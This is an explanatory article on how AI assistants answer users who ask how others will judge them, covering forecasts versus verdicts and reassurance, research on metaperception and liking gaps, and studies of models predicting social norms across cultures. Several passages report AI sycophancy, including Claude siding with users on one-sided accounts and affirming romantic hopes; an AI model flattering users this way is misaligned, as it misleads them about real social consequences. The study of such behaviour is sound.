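# How AI assistants should answer when users ask how others will judge them

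## What users are asking when they ask how others will judge them

Users ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether a message sounds clingy, whether friends will resent a decision, or whether colleagues will think less of them for turning down a project. To answer, an assistant has to estimate how people it has never dealt with will react, and the user may care a good deal about the answer.

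Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is going to miss a close friend's wedding because of a work trip, and asks, "Will everyone think I'm selfish?"

If the user means the question literally, she is asking for a forecast, which is a statement of what other people will probably think or do. The assistant might reply, "Your friend will probably feel hurt, at least at first. Most of the other guests won't give it much thought." But she may want to know whether she *is* selfish. Then she is asking for a verdict, which is the assistant's own judgement of whether she acted well, and a fitting reply would be "No. You gave plenty of notice, and you couldn't move the trip." Or she may feel awful and want reassurance, which is a reply meant to reduce the user's worry, whether or not its content is true, such as "You're obviously a caring friend, or this wouldn't bother you so much."

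### How one reply passes for another

The word "selfish" causes confusion because it puts a moral judgement inside a question about facts. The user is asking how other people will judge her, so an answer about her conduct easily sounds like a prediction of their reaction. If the assistant replies, "You did nothing wrong", that may be true, but the friend may still feel hurt, because people feel hurt by absences that are nobody's fault. A user who takes the reply as a prediction may skip the phone call that the friend was hoping for.

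The opposite confusion also occurs. If the assistant answers that the friend will probably feel hurt, the user may take this to mean that she deserves the friend's resentment. The prediction doesn't imply that, since people sometimes resent blameless acts and forgive bad ones.

The friend's actual reaction can count against a forecast, but it can't settle a verdict, which depends on reasons such as how much notice the user gave, whether she had promised to make a speech, and whether the trip could have waited. Reassurance is a somewhat different kind of category because it is defined by its aim, which almost any sentence can serve. A well-grounded forecast can reassure the user ("your friend told you to take the trip, and probably meant it"), and so can a sentence worded as a forecast with no estimate behind it ("nobody will even notice").

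*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes two real replies to someone who asks how to stop overthinking it when people don't text back. A human adviser suggests remembering all the times the asker couldn't reply at once, and assuming that friends are in the same position. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers that the anxiety is completely understandable and that the asker is not alone in it. The human reply contains the claim that the friends are probably just busy, while the quoted part of the model's reply contains no claim about them. Either reply could lead an anxious reader to believe that nobody is annoyed, but only the human gave a reason to believe it.

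Reassurance of the second sort can become social sycophancy, an assistant's unearned affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image. Cheng and colleagues base their account on "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They say an assistant can protect a user's face too much by affirming her or by not correcting her when she needs it. An assistant is being socially sycophantic if a user mentions that this is the third wedding she has missed for work and it replies that anyone who knows her will understand. Telling a considerate user that she was considerate is not sycophancy, because the praise is accurate.

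Real questions are often as mixed as the invented one. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In one of them, a young Indian user described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked if the couple's age difference was acceptable in India. The user could have been asking what families and neighbours would say, or what the assistant thought of the relationship. Someone who has just told the whole story may also be hoping for a yes.

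One of the two researchers read 100 conversations from each country that a classifier had labelled as mainly expressive, meaning that the user was sharing feelings or reflections. Conversations made up only of emotion were rare. In nearly all of them, the user asked for information, advice or help with a task, and the request was about what they had disclosed. No second coder checked the reading, so it describes the form such conversations take but can't establish how common they are. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a distressed user wants only comfort.

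### Whose reaction, and which part of it

A forecast needs a specific audience, meaning the people whose judgement it concerns, because "everyone" is too vague. In the wedding case, the audience might be the friend, the friend's new spouse, the old group from university and the user's manager, who may not agree. The forecast depends heavily on social distance, which is how close an observer is to the user. The friend is a strong tie, a colleague who hears about the trip is a weak tie, and someone who reads the story online is a stranger.

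What one audience thinks can be poor evidence of what another thinks. Cheng and colleagues take part of their material from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was at fault. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The human response was that the poster was in the wrong, because visitors to a park without bins should carry their rubbish home. Such verdicts are also evidence of how one audience judges, namely strangers who have read a short account by one of the parties. If the wedding story went up there, the replies might be a decent guide to what strangers think, but they could be a poor guide to the view of the friend, who has known the user for ten years and has a seating plan to redo.

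The user already has a metaperception, a belief about how others see her. She expects the wedding guests to think she is selfish. That belief may be right or wrong, and she may be asking the assistant partly to check it.

Even when the audience is a single person, what that person thinks, says and does are separate things to forecast. The friend may privately feel let down but say, "Of course you have to go, don't be silly," and over the following year may ring less often or exactly as often as before. Any of the three can differ from the others. People can be polite while resentful, and someone who makes an angry phone call may be acting normally a week later. "Your friend will be fine with it" might be right about what the friend will say but wrong about how the friend will feel, which may be what the user wanted to know.

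Which of these matters depends on why she is asking. If she is asking about her manager, she may care little about a moment of private irritation and a great deal about her next promotion. If she is asking about a close friend, she may care only about the friend's private feelings, which are also what she is least able to observe.

A base rate is how often a reaction occurs in comparable cases, before considering the details of the case at hand. If thirty of every hundred people whose close friend missed their wedding for work still resented it a month later, the base rate of lasting resentment would be 30%. Details such as how much notice the friend gave, or whether she had promised a speech, would move the estimate up or down from there. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and outcomes. An assistant is well calibrated if people feel hurt in about 70% of the cases where it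 puts the chance of hurt feelings at 70%. A single forecast can't show whether an assistant is well calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated assistant will sometimes give a 70% chance of hurt feelings when the friend turns out not to mind.

### How often people bring such questions to an assistant

The available counts cover broader categories than requests to predict how others will judge the user. The most detailed count is in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic drew a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. An automatic classifier marked about 38,000 of these, or 6%, as requests for personal guidance. Of the guidance conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11%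 about personal finance. Relationship guidance therefore made up about 0.7% of the filtered conversations.

Anthropic counted conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do, with openings like "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?", and excluded requests for objective information or general opinions. "Should I skip the wedding?" clearly fits that definition, but a classifier could reasonably include or exclude "Will everyone think I'm selfish?", which doesn't ask what to do. The 6% also includes questions about medication doses and credit card debt, which may not involve anyone's opinion. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people ask how others will judge them, or even set an upper limit on it. The 12% for relationships doesn't measure this either, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and a worry about what the boss will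 think probably went under career.

Some users in the data ask about other people's impressions of them. One user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic released in 2026, answered that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This looks like a careful answer, but it is the model's own reading of the messages and does not establish how the recipient took them.

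Claude's users are a small part of the public, so this section also looks at other assistants. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) surveyed American adults who use the internet in May 2026 and found that 27% had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, asked 1,000 of these people which chatbot they used most. ChatGPT was named by 54%, Gemini by 27% and Claude by 3%. The estimate that 27% of online adults use AI in these ways is generous, since it includes people who used a chatbot only for amusement. But 38% of the group, or about one in ten online adults, had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices.

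A larger share of the group, 53%, agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. That statement is closer to the wedding question, but it had no time limit and respondents only had to agree with it, so the 38% is safer to rely on. Neither figure can be compared with Anthropic's 6%, because the survey counts people who did something at least once and Anthropic counts conversations.

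*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support, which is closer to reassurance than to forecasting. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot by purpose. Feedback or advice ranked second, behind searching for information, but that category also covers brainstorming and emotional support, and the paper gives ranks without percentages. The evidence shows that personal advice is an ordinary use of these systems, but it is still unknown how much of it consists of questions like the wedding one.

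### Why the question is hard to answer

The assistant has only the user's side of the story. She mentioned the work trip, but not that she also missed the engagement party or that a colleague had offered to travel in her place. She isn't necessarily hiding these facts, and she may not realize that they are the ones her friend will dwell on.

In one study, Anthropic rated a quarter of the relationship conversations as sycophantic. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other party was at fault, based only on the user's account. It also helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendly behaviour because they had asked it to. In those cases, Claude misjudged what someone privately thought, using only evidence from a user who hoped the interest was real.

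The assistant also usually doesn't know the audience. The user can describe her friend, but if she already expects resentment, she will tend to recall the times her friend seemed resentful. Someone who knows them both can better predict how the friend will react, and might remember that she still brings up a birthday dinner from years ago. Some users have such people to consult. In Anthropic's data, 22% mentioned having sought support elsewhere, including from family, friends, professionals and digital sources.

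An assistant seldom learns whether its prediction was right, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. The user's conversation may end weeks before the wedding, and she has no particular reason to return and report how the friend took it. Researchers have little more information. Anthropic could not see from its transcripts how people acted on the guidance, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella observed what users asked without learning whether the answers helped.

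*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that personal and social questions lack a ground truth, so neither users nor developers can easily tell whether a reply is sycophantic. That seems fair for verdicts but a little too strong for forecasts, because there will be a fact about whether the friend resented the absence, even if nobody reports it.

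Even if the user told the assistant how the friend reacted, that would not always show whether the prediction was right. If the assistant warns that the friend will feel hurt, the user may phone that evening, and the friend, pleased by the call, may not mind. A simple tally of outcomes would count that warning as a miss.

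## How well people guess what others think of them

The user who will miss the wedding already expects everyone to think she is selfish. The assistant's answer will confirm or correct that guess, so it helps to know how accurate such guesses usually are.

Psychologists use the term meta-accuracy for how closely a metaperception matches what others actually think. A person can be accurate in one sense but not in another. For example, someone may correctly rank her colleagues by how much they like her but slightly underestimate how much each one does.

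### Knowing the group better than the person

Kenny and DePaulo (1993), in *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, reviewed eight studies with a total of 569 undergraduates. In each study, people met or lived with several others, rated them, and guessed what ratings they got in return. Including several others matters because a correct guess about one person can have different explanations. If a user correctly guesses that her friend finds her considerate, she may have read her friend well. But she may also think that everyone finds her considerate, or her friend may think well of everybody.

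The social relations model separates these possibilities by splitting each rating into parts. Suppose the old university group rate one another's considerateness out of ten, and the average rating is 6. The friend who is getting married rates everyone about a point higher than other people do, and the group rates the user about a point above average. Based on those two facts alone, we would expect the friend to give the user 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. If she actually gives a 7, the one-point difference is the relationship effect, the part of her view that is specific to this user.

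The user's guesses split in the same way. General meta-accuracy is the correlation, across people, between how well others regard them overall and how well they think others regard them overall. Person-specific meta-accuracy is the correlation between the relationship effects in the guesses and those in the real ratings. It is high when people can tell who thinks unusually well or badly of them.

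Kenny and DePaulo found that general accuracy averaged .51 for personality traits and .47 for liking, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Person-specific accuracy averaged .13 for traits and .18 for liking. A correlation of .13 means that the guesses account for less than 2% of the variation in what particular people thought. An opinion peculiar to one person is hard to measure, which lowers the figure, but the trait results rose only a little where Kenny and DePaulo could correct for this.

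People are bad at guessing how impressions of them differ from person to person, largely because they tend to assume they make the same impression on everyone. About 55% of the variation in their guesses came from a tendency to expect the same judgment from every partner, whereas only 26% of the variation in their ratings of other people came from a tendency to rate everyone alike. They also made almost no allowance for some judges being harsher than others.

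Kenny and DePaulo argue that this constant expectation comes from self-image. People's ratings of themselves correlated at .87 on average with how they thought others generally saw them, after corrections for measurement error. People might assume that their personality, as they see it, is obvious to others. They might judge their own behaviour and assume that others judge it the same way. Or they might work out what impression their behaviour would give, even where they see it differently themselves. Kenny and DePaulo lean towards the last explanation, partly because of an experiment in which women received feedback on a performance in front of an observer. The women expected the observer's opinion of them to change, although their opinion of themselves did not.

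"Everyone will think I'm selfish" fits the pattern rather well. The user feels selfish and assumes a hundred guests will all see her that way, though they differ in how well they know her and how easily they take offence.

The claim that people's self-image shapes their guesses is less certain than the correlations behind it, because none of the eight studies recorded how participants behaved or varied the feedback they received. The participants also rated each other only on positive traits, and most had only just met. Results for those who knew each other better are mixed. Students who lived in the same dormitory group, and had known each other for 14 months on average, had a person-specific accuracy of .10 for traits. But in a study of 48 students who moved in as strangers, person-specific accuracy about liking rose from .35 after one week to .43 after eight, while general accuracy fell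 from .40 to .21. The eight-week comparison was the only one in which person-specific accuracy was higher than general accuracy. Kenny and DePaulo suspect that long acquaintance can even make people less attentive, because they think they already know what they will see, but none of these studies included friends who had known each other for ten years.

### Guessing too low

Other studies test whether people's guesses are too favorable or too harsh, and usually find them too harsh. *Do Others Judge Us as Harshly as We Think?* (Savitsky, Epley and Gilovich, 2001) reports four studies of embarrassment. Some participants imagined committing a social blunder, some failed publicly at an intellectual task, and some heard themselves described in an embarrassing way. They expected harsher judgement than they got, partly because they focused on the mishap and overlooked the circumstances that softened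 the onlookers' view of it.

No mishap is necessary. Boothby et al. (2018), in *The Liking Gap in Conversations*, asked pairs of strangers to talk for five minutes and then to report how much they liked their partner and how much they thought their partner liked them. On a seven-point scale, the average liking was 5.82 and the average guess was 5.17. Since everyone in a pair both gives and receives a rating, average liking given must equal average liking received, so the difference has to be a mistake. Boothby et al. call it the liking gap, and they looked for it in several settings:

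| Setting | People analysed | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute talk with prompts | 34 | 0.65 of a point (seven-point scale) |
| Five-minute talk on any subject | 84 | 0.57 (seven-point scale) |
| Talk of 2 to 45 minutes | 102 | 0.38 (seven-point scale) |
| Public workshop, rating how interesting the partner was | 100 | 0.68 (five-point scale) |
| First-year students sharing rooms, September to May | 102 | 0.36 over the year, none in May (seven-point scale) |

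Boothby et al. did not preregister these studies (publish their design and analysis plans in advance), but the gap appears in every setting. These people only somewhat underestimated how much their partners liked them. Their guess of 5.17 is well above the middle of the scale, so they thought they were liked and were far from expecting condemnation.

Modesty may also explain part of the gap, if people reported lower guesses than they held. To test this, Boothby et al. offered half of the students a chance to win $100 for accurate guesses. The offer made no difference, but they made it only in May, when the gap had already disappeared.

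The gap was 1.14 points for the shyest third of participants and 0.25, too small to distinguish from zero, for the least shy. This is weaker evidence for reassuring shy users in particular than it seems, because the gap compares how much people liked their partners with how much they thought their partners liked them. Liking given and liking received must be equal on average across the whole sample, but not within the shy third, whose partners may have liked them a little less than they liked their partners. About two thirds of the difference between the shyest and the least shy came from shy people liking their partners more, and only a third from their guessing lower.

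Memory may help explain why people guess low. Boothby et al. found that participants remembered more negative moments when thinking about their partner's impression of them than when thinking about their own impression of the partner. Outsiders could apparently see the partners' liking. Two research assistants watched 15 of the recorded conversations, and their estimates tracked how much the speakers really liked each other. Their estimates tracked the speakers' own guesses less closely, though that comparison is shaky with so few conversations. An assistant has only the user's account, so it is worse placed to judge than those observers.

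Moon, Gan and Critcher (2020), in *The Overblown Implications Effect*, found a related error in eight studies. Even before they perform, people overestimate how much others will infer about their abilities from a single success or failure. In a plain summary of the work, Moon and Critcher give as examples an overcooked steak, a misspelled word in a handwritten note and an acquaintance's forgotten name. They advise worriers to think of all the other ways they could show that they can cook, or are intelligent or considerate.

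People overestimate how much others will infer from a single success as well as a single failure. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, quotes the researchers on drivers who park well and wrongly believe they have shown their whole driving ability. In the wedding example, the user treats one absence as proof of her character, but her friend has ten years of other evidence. This is less reassuring for a user who is missing her third wedding for work, because her friend is then judging a pattern.

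The preprint *Self-Critical Biases in Meta-Perceptions Distort How People Approach Potential Friends* reports four preregistered studies with 1,211 people from colleges and the wider community. Participants expected others to judge their invitations to potential friends more harshly than they judged other people who made the same invitations. This bias was smaller in older participants. The negative judgements participants feared fell into two groups: seeming anxious or awkward, and seeming desperate or creepy. The second group is close to what users mean when they ask whether a message sounds clingy.

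Those studies compare how people expect to be judged with how they judge others. They do not measure what any real recipient thought of the participants. If people are kinder to an inviter in a questionnaire than to one who is waiting for their reply, the expectations could be more accurate than they appear.

### When the guess is right, or too kind

The average error people make in guessing what others think of them is a poor guide to any one person's error. Elsaadawy and Carlson, psychologists at the University of Toronto, compared what people believed others thought of their personality with what those others reported, in six studies that included friends and family as well as new acquaintances. Just under half of participants underestimated how positively others saw them, 34% were accurate, and 18% overestimated. Underestimates occurred in close relationships too. An assistant that told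 every user "people think better of you than you fear" would therefore be wrong about roughly half of them.

The direction of the error also depends on the trait and the setting. Elsaadawy and Carlson found that people who met someone one-on-one overestimated how outgoing they had seemed, while people who met in a small group underestimated it. They suggest that people's own talking is more noticeable when they have to keep a conversation going with one person, and their silences are more noticeable in a group. A paper that follows up Moon's work, *Overblown Implications Effect*, also concludes from earlier experiments that such errors vary with context. In one of those experiments, people worried less about how noticeable their shirts were if they faced the group after a delay. A user's guess may therefore be least accurate when she consults an assistant minutes after sending an awkward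 message.

People who worry about how others see them are sometimes right. Kenny and DePaulo found that socially anxious people expected to make a poor impression, and in the two studies that allowed a check, others rated them lower (the correlation was -.32 in both). Depression and low self-esteem also lower people's guesses, but a low guess can still be correct.

People can also underestimate how harshly others will judge them, particularly when they are being evasive. *Let It Go* (Kardas, Kumar and Epley, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which participants imagined that they had smoked marijuana and that a job application asked about drug use. Given a choice between "Yes" and "Choose not to answer", 71% chose not to answer. Participants in the role of employer were somewhat more interested in hiring people who answered "Yes" than people who declined to answer.

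Kardas and colleagues' twelve experiments come closer to the user's situation than most of this research, because many of them involve friends, relatives and partners. Kardas and colleagues point out that the embarrassment studies by Savitsky and colleagues used only strangers. In their own field experiments, people wrote down a real secret they had been keeping from someone they knew, then revealed it to that person, and were judged less harshly than they expected. So people are too pessimistic even in close relationships and about things that matter. Kardas and colleagues argue that the listener thinks better of the speaker for being trusting and open, which the speaker, preoccupied with the bad news, doesn't expect. But missing a wedding doesn't have this benefit, unless the user is unusually frank in explaining why.

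### Does this mean the user shouldn't worry?

An assistant that knew this research might tell the user not to worry, because people overestimate how harshly others judge them. That is reasonable for most of the wedding guests, since someone like a cousin of the groom is unlikely to think much about the character of a person who isn't there. Savitsky, Gilovich and colleagues (2003), in *Is Our Absence as Conspicuous as We Think?*, found that people who are absent from a group overestimate how much the others will notice, and think their absence affected the group more than the others think it did.

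Unlike an onlooker who sees a stranger fail a test, the friend loses something. She wanted the user at her wedding, and she may have paid for the meal. The onlooker has little reason to blame the stranger once he has allowed for the circumstances, but the friend can be hurt even if she doesn't think the user was selfish. The research on harsh judgement is mostly about blame, and the user needs to know about the hurt as well.

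Studies of declined invitations deal more directly with hurt feelings. *New psychology study reveals we overestimate the consequences of declining social invitations* (Dolan, 2024) describes five studies by the marketing researchers Julian Givi and Colleen Kirk. In one, 406 people imagined either declining a friend's invitation to a museum or having a friend decline theirs. In another, one member of each of 208 couples invited their partner to something like dinner or a film, and the partner declined, as the researchers had instructed. Those who declined consistently expected more anger, disappointment and damage to the relationship than those who had invited them reported.

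Givi began the work after making himself go to an inconvenient wedding because he was afraid of upsetting the couple. But the studies covered small outings that the two people could easily reschedule, and the results may not extend to weddings, where people may feel more strongly. The excuse was always that the person wanted to stay at home and relax. A work trip is a better excuse, but a wedding is a worse thing to miss, so it isn't obvious which way the user's case differs overall.

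In *How to decline an invitation without hurting a relationship*, Donnelly and Whillans report that 132 engaged people felt less close to wedding guests who had declined for lack of time than to guests who had declined for lack of money, and trusted them less. The full paper, *Communicating Resource Scarcity and Interpersonal Connection* (Donnelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), attributes the difference to a belief that people have more control over their time than over their money. Another possible explanation is that guests who were already less close to the couple were more likely to say that they were busy. The comparison also doesn't show whether absent guests expected more resentment than the couple felt, which is what the assistant would need to know.

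Even if the user is overestimating how hurt her friend will be, her friend may still be very hurt. For example, she might expect the hurt to be 9 out of 10 when it turns out to be 7. If she had expected only mild disappointment, the usual correction of lowering her estimate might take her further from the truth. The assistant therefore has to find out what she expects before it can use this research to correct her, and "everyone will think I'm selfish" gives it little information about that.

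The evidence supports a modest shift in the user's expectations. If she fears that her friend will be furious or end the friendship, that fear is more likely to be too strong than too weak, and an assistant can honestly tell her so. It has much less basis for telling her that the friend won't mind. If that turned out to be wrong, it could also do harm, because she would have less reason to explain why she is declining. Donnelly and Whillans found that people who decline for lack of time can limit the damage by explaining what is keeping them busy, such as a tight deadline at work.

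## How well AI models predict social disapproval

An assistant that tells a user her fears of being judged are exaggerated replaces her guess with its own, which helps her only if its guess is better. Researchers have mostly tested models on predicting the judgments of groups, such as how Americans in general would rate some behaviour. Group averages are easier to predict than one person's reaction because individual quirks cancel out. If a user who will miss a friend's wedding asks what "everyone" will think, a forecast about a group is roughly what she needs for the cousins and colleagues, but a forecast of the friend's reaction needs separate evidence.

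### What Americans think on average

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 ordinary behaviours, such as crying, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as on a bus, in church and at a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked each model five times per scenario to estimate the average rating Americans would give, and averaged its answers.

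People and models were scored by mean absolute error, the average distance between their answers and the group's average ratings. If the group's average for singing on a bus were 4, answers of 2 and 6 would both be two points off. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, was off by 0.68 of a point on average, closer than any of the 555 people. Three later models were each more accurate than at least 96% of the people.

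| Model | Average error (points) | People it beat | People it beat, answering in whole numbers | Error on drinking water at a job interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% | +2.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% | +1.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% | +2.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% | +1.46 |

People could answer only in whole numbers, so nobody could exactly match an average such as 5.39. When Strimling and colleagues rounded the models' answers too, two people did better than GPT-4.5, and the other models did slightly worse than before. The whole-number format therefore explains very little of the models' lead.

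A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the models predicted the average while the people gave their own ratings. Suppose five people rate laughing in a lift at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. All five may know that opinion is spread around 5, but four of them will still score an error because they were asked for their own rating. A model that answers 5 will score better than those four even if it knows no more than they do about what other people think.

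Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they think the shared norm is, so every rating is an estimate of the same thing. That seems right for belching in church but less convincing for behaviours people disagree about. An average near the middle of the scale can hide a split between people who find a behaviour natural and people who would never do it. They acknowledge as a limitation that people and models were given different tasks, and suggest giving both the same one. Their result shows that models predict the average well, but it doesn't show that people are bad at predicting it, or that a model would beat the user's own guess about what the wedding guests will think.

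An error of 0.68 on a ten-point scale is small regardless of how well people would have done. Part of that error comes from noise in the human averages, which have a median standard error of 0.32.

Results for moral judgements are similar. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how 727 Americans rated 144 short moral scenarios on a scale from -4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). GPT-5's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at .97. Half of the scenarios were new, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and on those the four models tested still reached correlations between .89 and .95. Correlations this high are easier to get when a list contains both helpful and harmful acts, because telling the two apart is enough to produce much of the correlation. GPT-5's mean squared error was 1.00, so its ratings were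 typically about a point away from the human average.

In that test the models gave their own moral ratings, which happened to predict the average American's judgments well, but the bride may judge differently.

An average also doesn't show whether *everyone* will think something. If the guests are mildly forgiving on average, it could be that nobody minds much, or that most don't care and a few are furious. Researchers often try to estimate this spread by asking a model the same question hundreds of times and treating each answer as if it came from a different person. Dillion and colleagues found that this was among the worst methods, and that it generally worked better to ask the model directly how much people would disagree or, for GPT-5, what share of people would choose each rating. The models predicted the amount of disagreement fairly well, but they were poor at identifying which of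 their own estimates were likely to be wrong.

### Errors that models share

The last column of the table shows that all four models overestimated how appropriate people consider it to drink water at a job interview. People gave it an average rating of 5.39, barely on the appropriate side of the scale, while the models' estimates ranged from about 6.9 to 8.3. If an applicant had asked any of the models whether the interviewer would mind, the answer would have been more reassuring than the ratings justify.

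Strimling and colleagues don't explain the error about water. All four models also rated kissing at the movies too favourably, and the researchers suggest this is because films and novels show couples kissing in cinemas more often than they show the annoyance of people sitting nearby. The models rated mumbling at the movies two to three points too low, possibly because "mumbling" sounds like a fault, even though it is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Strimling and colleagues say these explanations are guesses, because they couldn't inspect how the models reached their answers.

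Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between .29 and .60. When one model was too lenient about a behaviour, the others tended to be too lenient as well. A user who gets the same answer from ChatGPT and Gemini therefore has less confirmation than she may think.

Some errors were much smaller in later models. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, while people rated it at 7.72, and the three later models came within about a point of the human rating. But newer models were not closer overall. GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variation between scenarios than GPT-4.5 did (91% against 89%), so it was a little better at ranking them, but its estimates were further from the human averages. A model might correctly rate missing a wedding as worse than missing a birthday dinner and still misjudge how bad people think either one is.

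The scenarios are also much less detailed than what a user would describe. "Cry on a bus" omits the reason for the crying and the person's relationship to whoever is watching. The wedding question includes both, and the answer depends on them. A rating of how appropriate an action is also differs from an opinion of the person doing it. A passenger may think a bus is the wrong place to cry and feel only sympathy for the person crying.

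### When the audience lives somewhere else

Three of the same researchers, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, later repeated the exercise across cultures in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They used ratings of 150 scenarios, on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5, from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5 and three models from 2026 to estimate the average ratings in each society.

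Within a single society, the models' estimates correlated with the survey averages at between .83 and .87, so the models mostly distinguished behaviours people there accept from those they don't. But a model could get much of that score by identifying what is rude almost everywhere. To isolate how well the models captured cultural differences, Eriksson and colleagues took one scenario at a time and examined how far apart the societies were on it and which were stricter.

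The models greatly underestimated the differences between societies. On average, the spread of their estimates was between 43% and 49% of the spread in the survey. Suppose people in one country rate using a phone in a restaurant at 0.5 and people in another rate it at -0.5. A model whose spread is 47% of the survey's would typically estimate about 0.24 and -0.24. A visitor to the stricter country who relied on the model would expect only about half as much disapproval as people there feel.

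This example understates the error because it assumes that the model correctly identifies the stricter country, which it often doesn't. The correlation between the estimates and the survey across societies averaged between .23 and .33, and it was below .30 for about half or more of the scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues also measured the two faults together. Where a society rated a behaviour one point more acceptable than the average society did, the models' estimates rose by only 0.17 to 0.44 of a point, depending on the model and the region of the world.

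| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | Correlation across societies | Respondents it beat, average of 90 societies | Closest profile when no society is named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | 55% | United States |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | 46% | United States |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | 82% | Australia |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | 58% | United States |

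In the earlier American study, every model was closer to the average than nearly all respondents were. Across the 90 societies, the models typically beat closer to half of respondents, and in each model's worst society the share fell to between 2% and 17%. The scenarios, the scale and most of the models were different, so the drop isn't due only to leaving the United States. The models also ran with different reasoning settings, and Eriksson and colleagues warn against using these shares to rank them.

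The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. To test whether the models had been describing a different population, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students. The correlation with the students' own ratings rose only from .28 to .30. Correcting for sampling noise helped slightly more, raising the range of correlations to between .26 and .40.

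Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey results at around .6 for kissing on the mouth and flirting, but at only .12 for using a mobile phone and .07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues also had data on what people thought the objection to each behaviour would be. The models were more accurate for behaviours where more people named vulgarity, but not for those where more people named inconsiderateness. This may be because people write openly about how their society treats public kissing and say much less about ordinary manners, though the explanation is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours. Still, if anyone objects to a missed wedding, it will be because it seems inconsiderate, so there is no reason to expect the higher accuracy found for behaviours considered vulgar.

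Asking the models in the local language improved their predictions modestly. In 16 societies, the correlations rose by between .04 and .12. The predictions also differed more between societies, though not always in the right directions. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a good test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

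Many users won't say where they live, so it matters which society a model's answers reflect by default. Eriksson and colleagues asked models for ratings without naming a country, then compared these default ratings with each model's estimates for 90 named societies. For three models, the closest match was the model's own estimate for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was Australia, with the United States a very close second. But the default ratings were not especially close to what Americans had actually said. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the societies by how close their survey results were to a model's default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th. A user in Lagos who asks what "people" will think may therefore get a forecast based on the model's estimate of American opinion, which doesn't match the views of people in Lagos or the United States particularly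 well.

Some other results are higher but not directly comparable. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a correlation of .60 with average answers to questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries. They calculated that figure over every combination of question and country, so it partly measures how well a model predicts which statements are popular in most places, which the correlations of .23 to .33 exclude.

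Models' errors about moral values also vary systematically by country. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which the psychologist Aliah Zewail and colleagues compared models' estimates of people's moral values with questionnaire answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia care about morality, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Asking in local languages did not remove the pattern. The study tested older models, including GPT-4o and early versions of Gemini, so the size of the error may have changed. Dolan mentions the risk that a chatbot might put a person's own boundaries ahead of family loyalty where families put loyalty first. Such a chatbot might tell a user that her relatives will respect her decision to skip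 a wedding, when they regard attendance as a duty.

Eriksson and colleagues found smaller errors for more developed societies too, but most of that difference disappeared once they controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. Across the whole sample, all four models rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable than the respondents did, by between 0.19 and 0.64 of a point on average. If models overestimate disapproval, they may also overestimate what people will do about it.

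### What observers will do

People disapprove of many things without reacting to them. One research team tested whether models predict this, using 450 descriptions of norm violations and answers from 871 people in the United States. Participants said how observers would feel and what those observers would do, depending on whether the observer was a strong tie, a weak tie or a stranger. The team counted gossip, reports to someone in authority, confrontation and avoidance as sanctions. Doing nothing, praising the person and supporting them did not count.

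The raters expected 22% of strong ties, 38% of weak ties and 60% of strangers to do nothing. They expected some of the other strong ties to offer support rather than punish the offender. The six models tested predicted sanctions where people expected nothing to happen, and they agreed with people least about strangers. In the wedding example, a model with this bias might warn the user that colleagues will gossip or keep their distance when most people would expect them to do neither.

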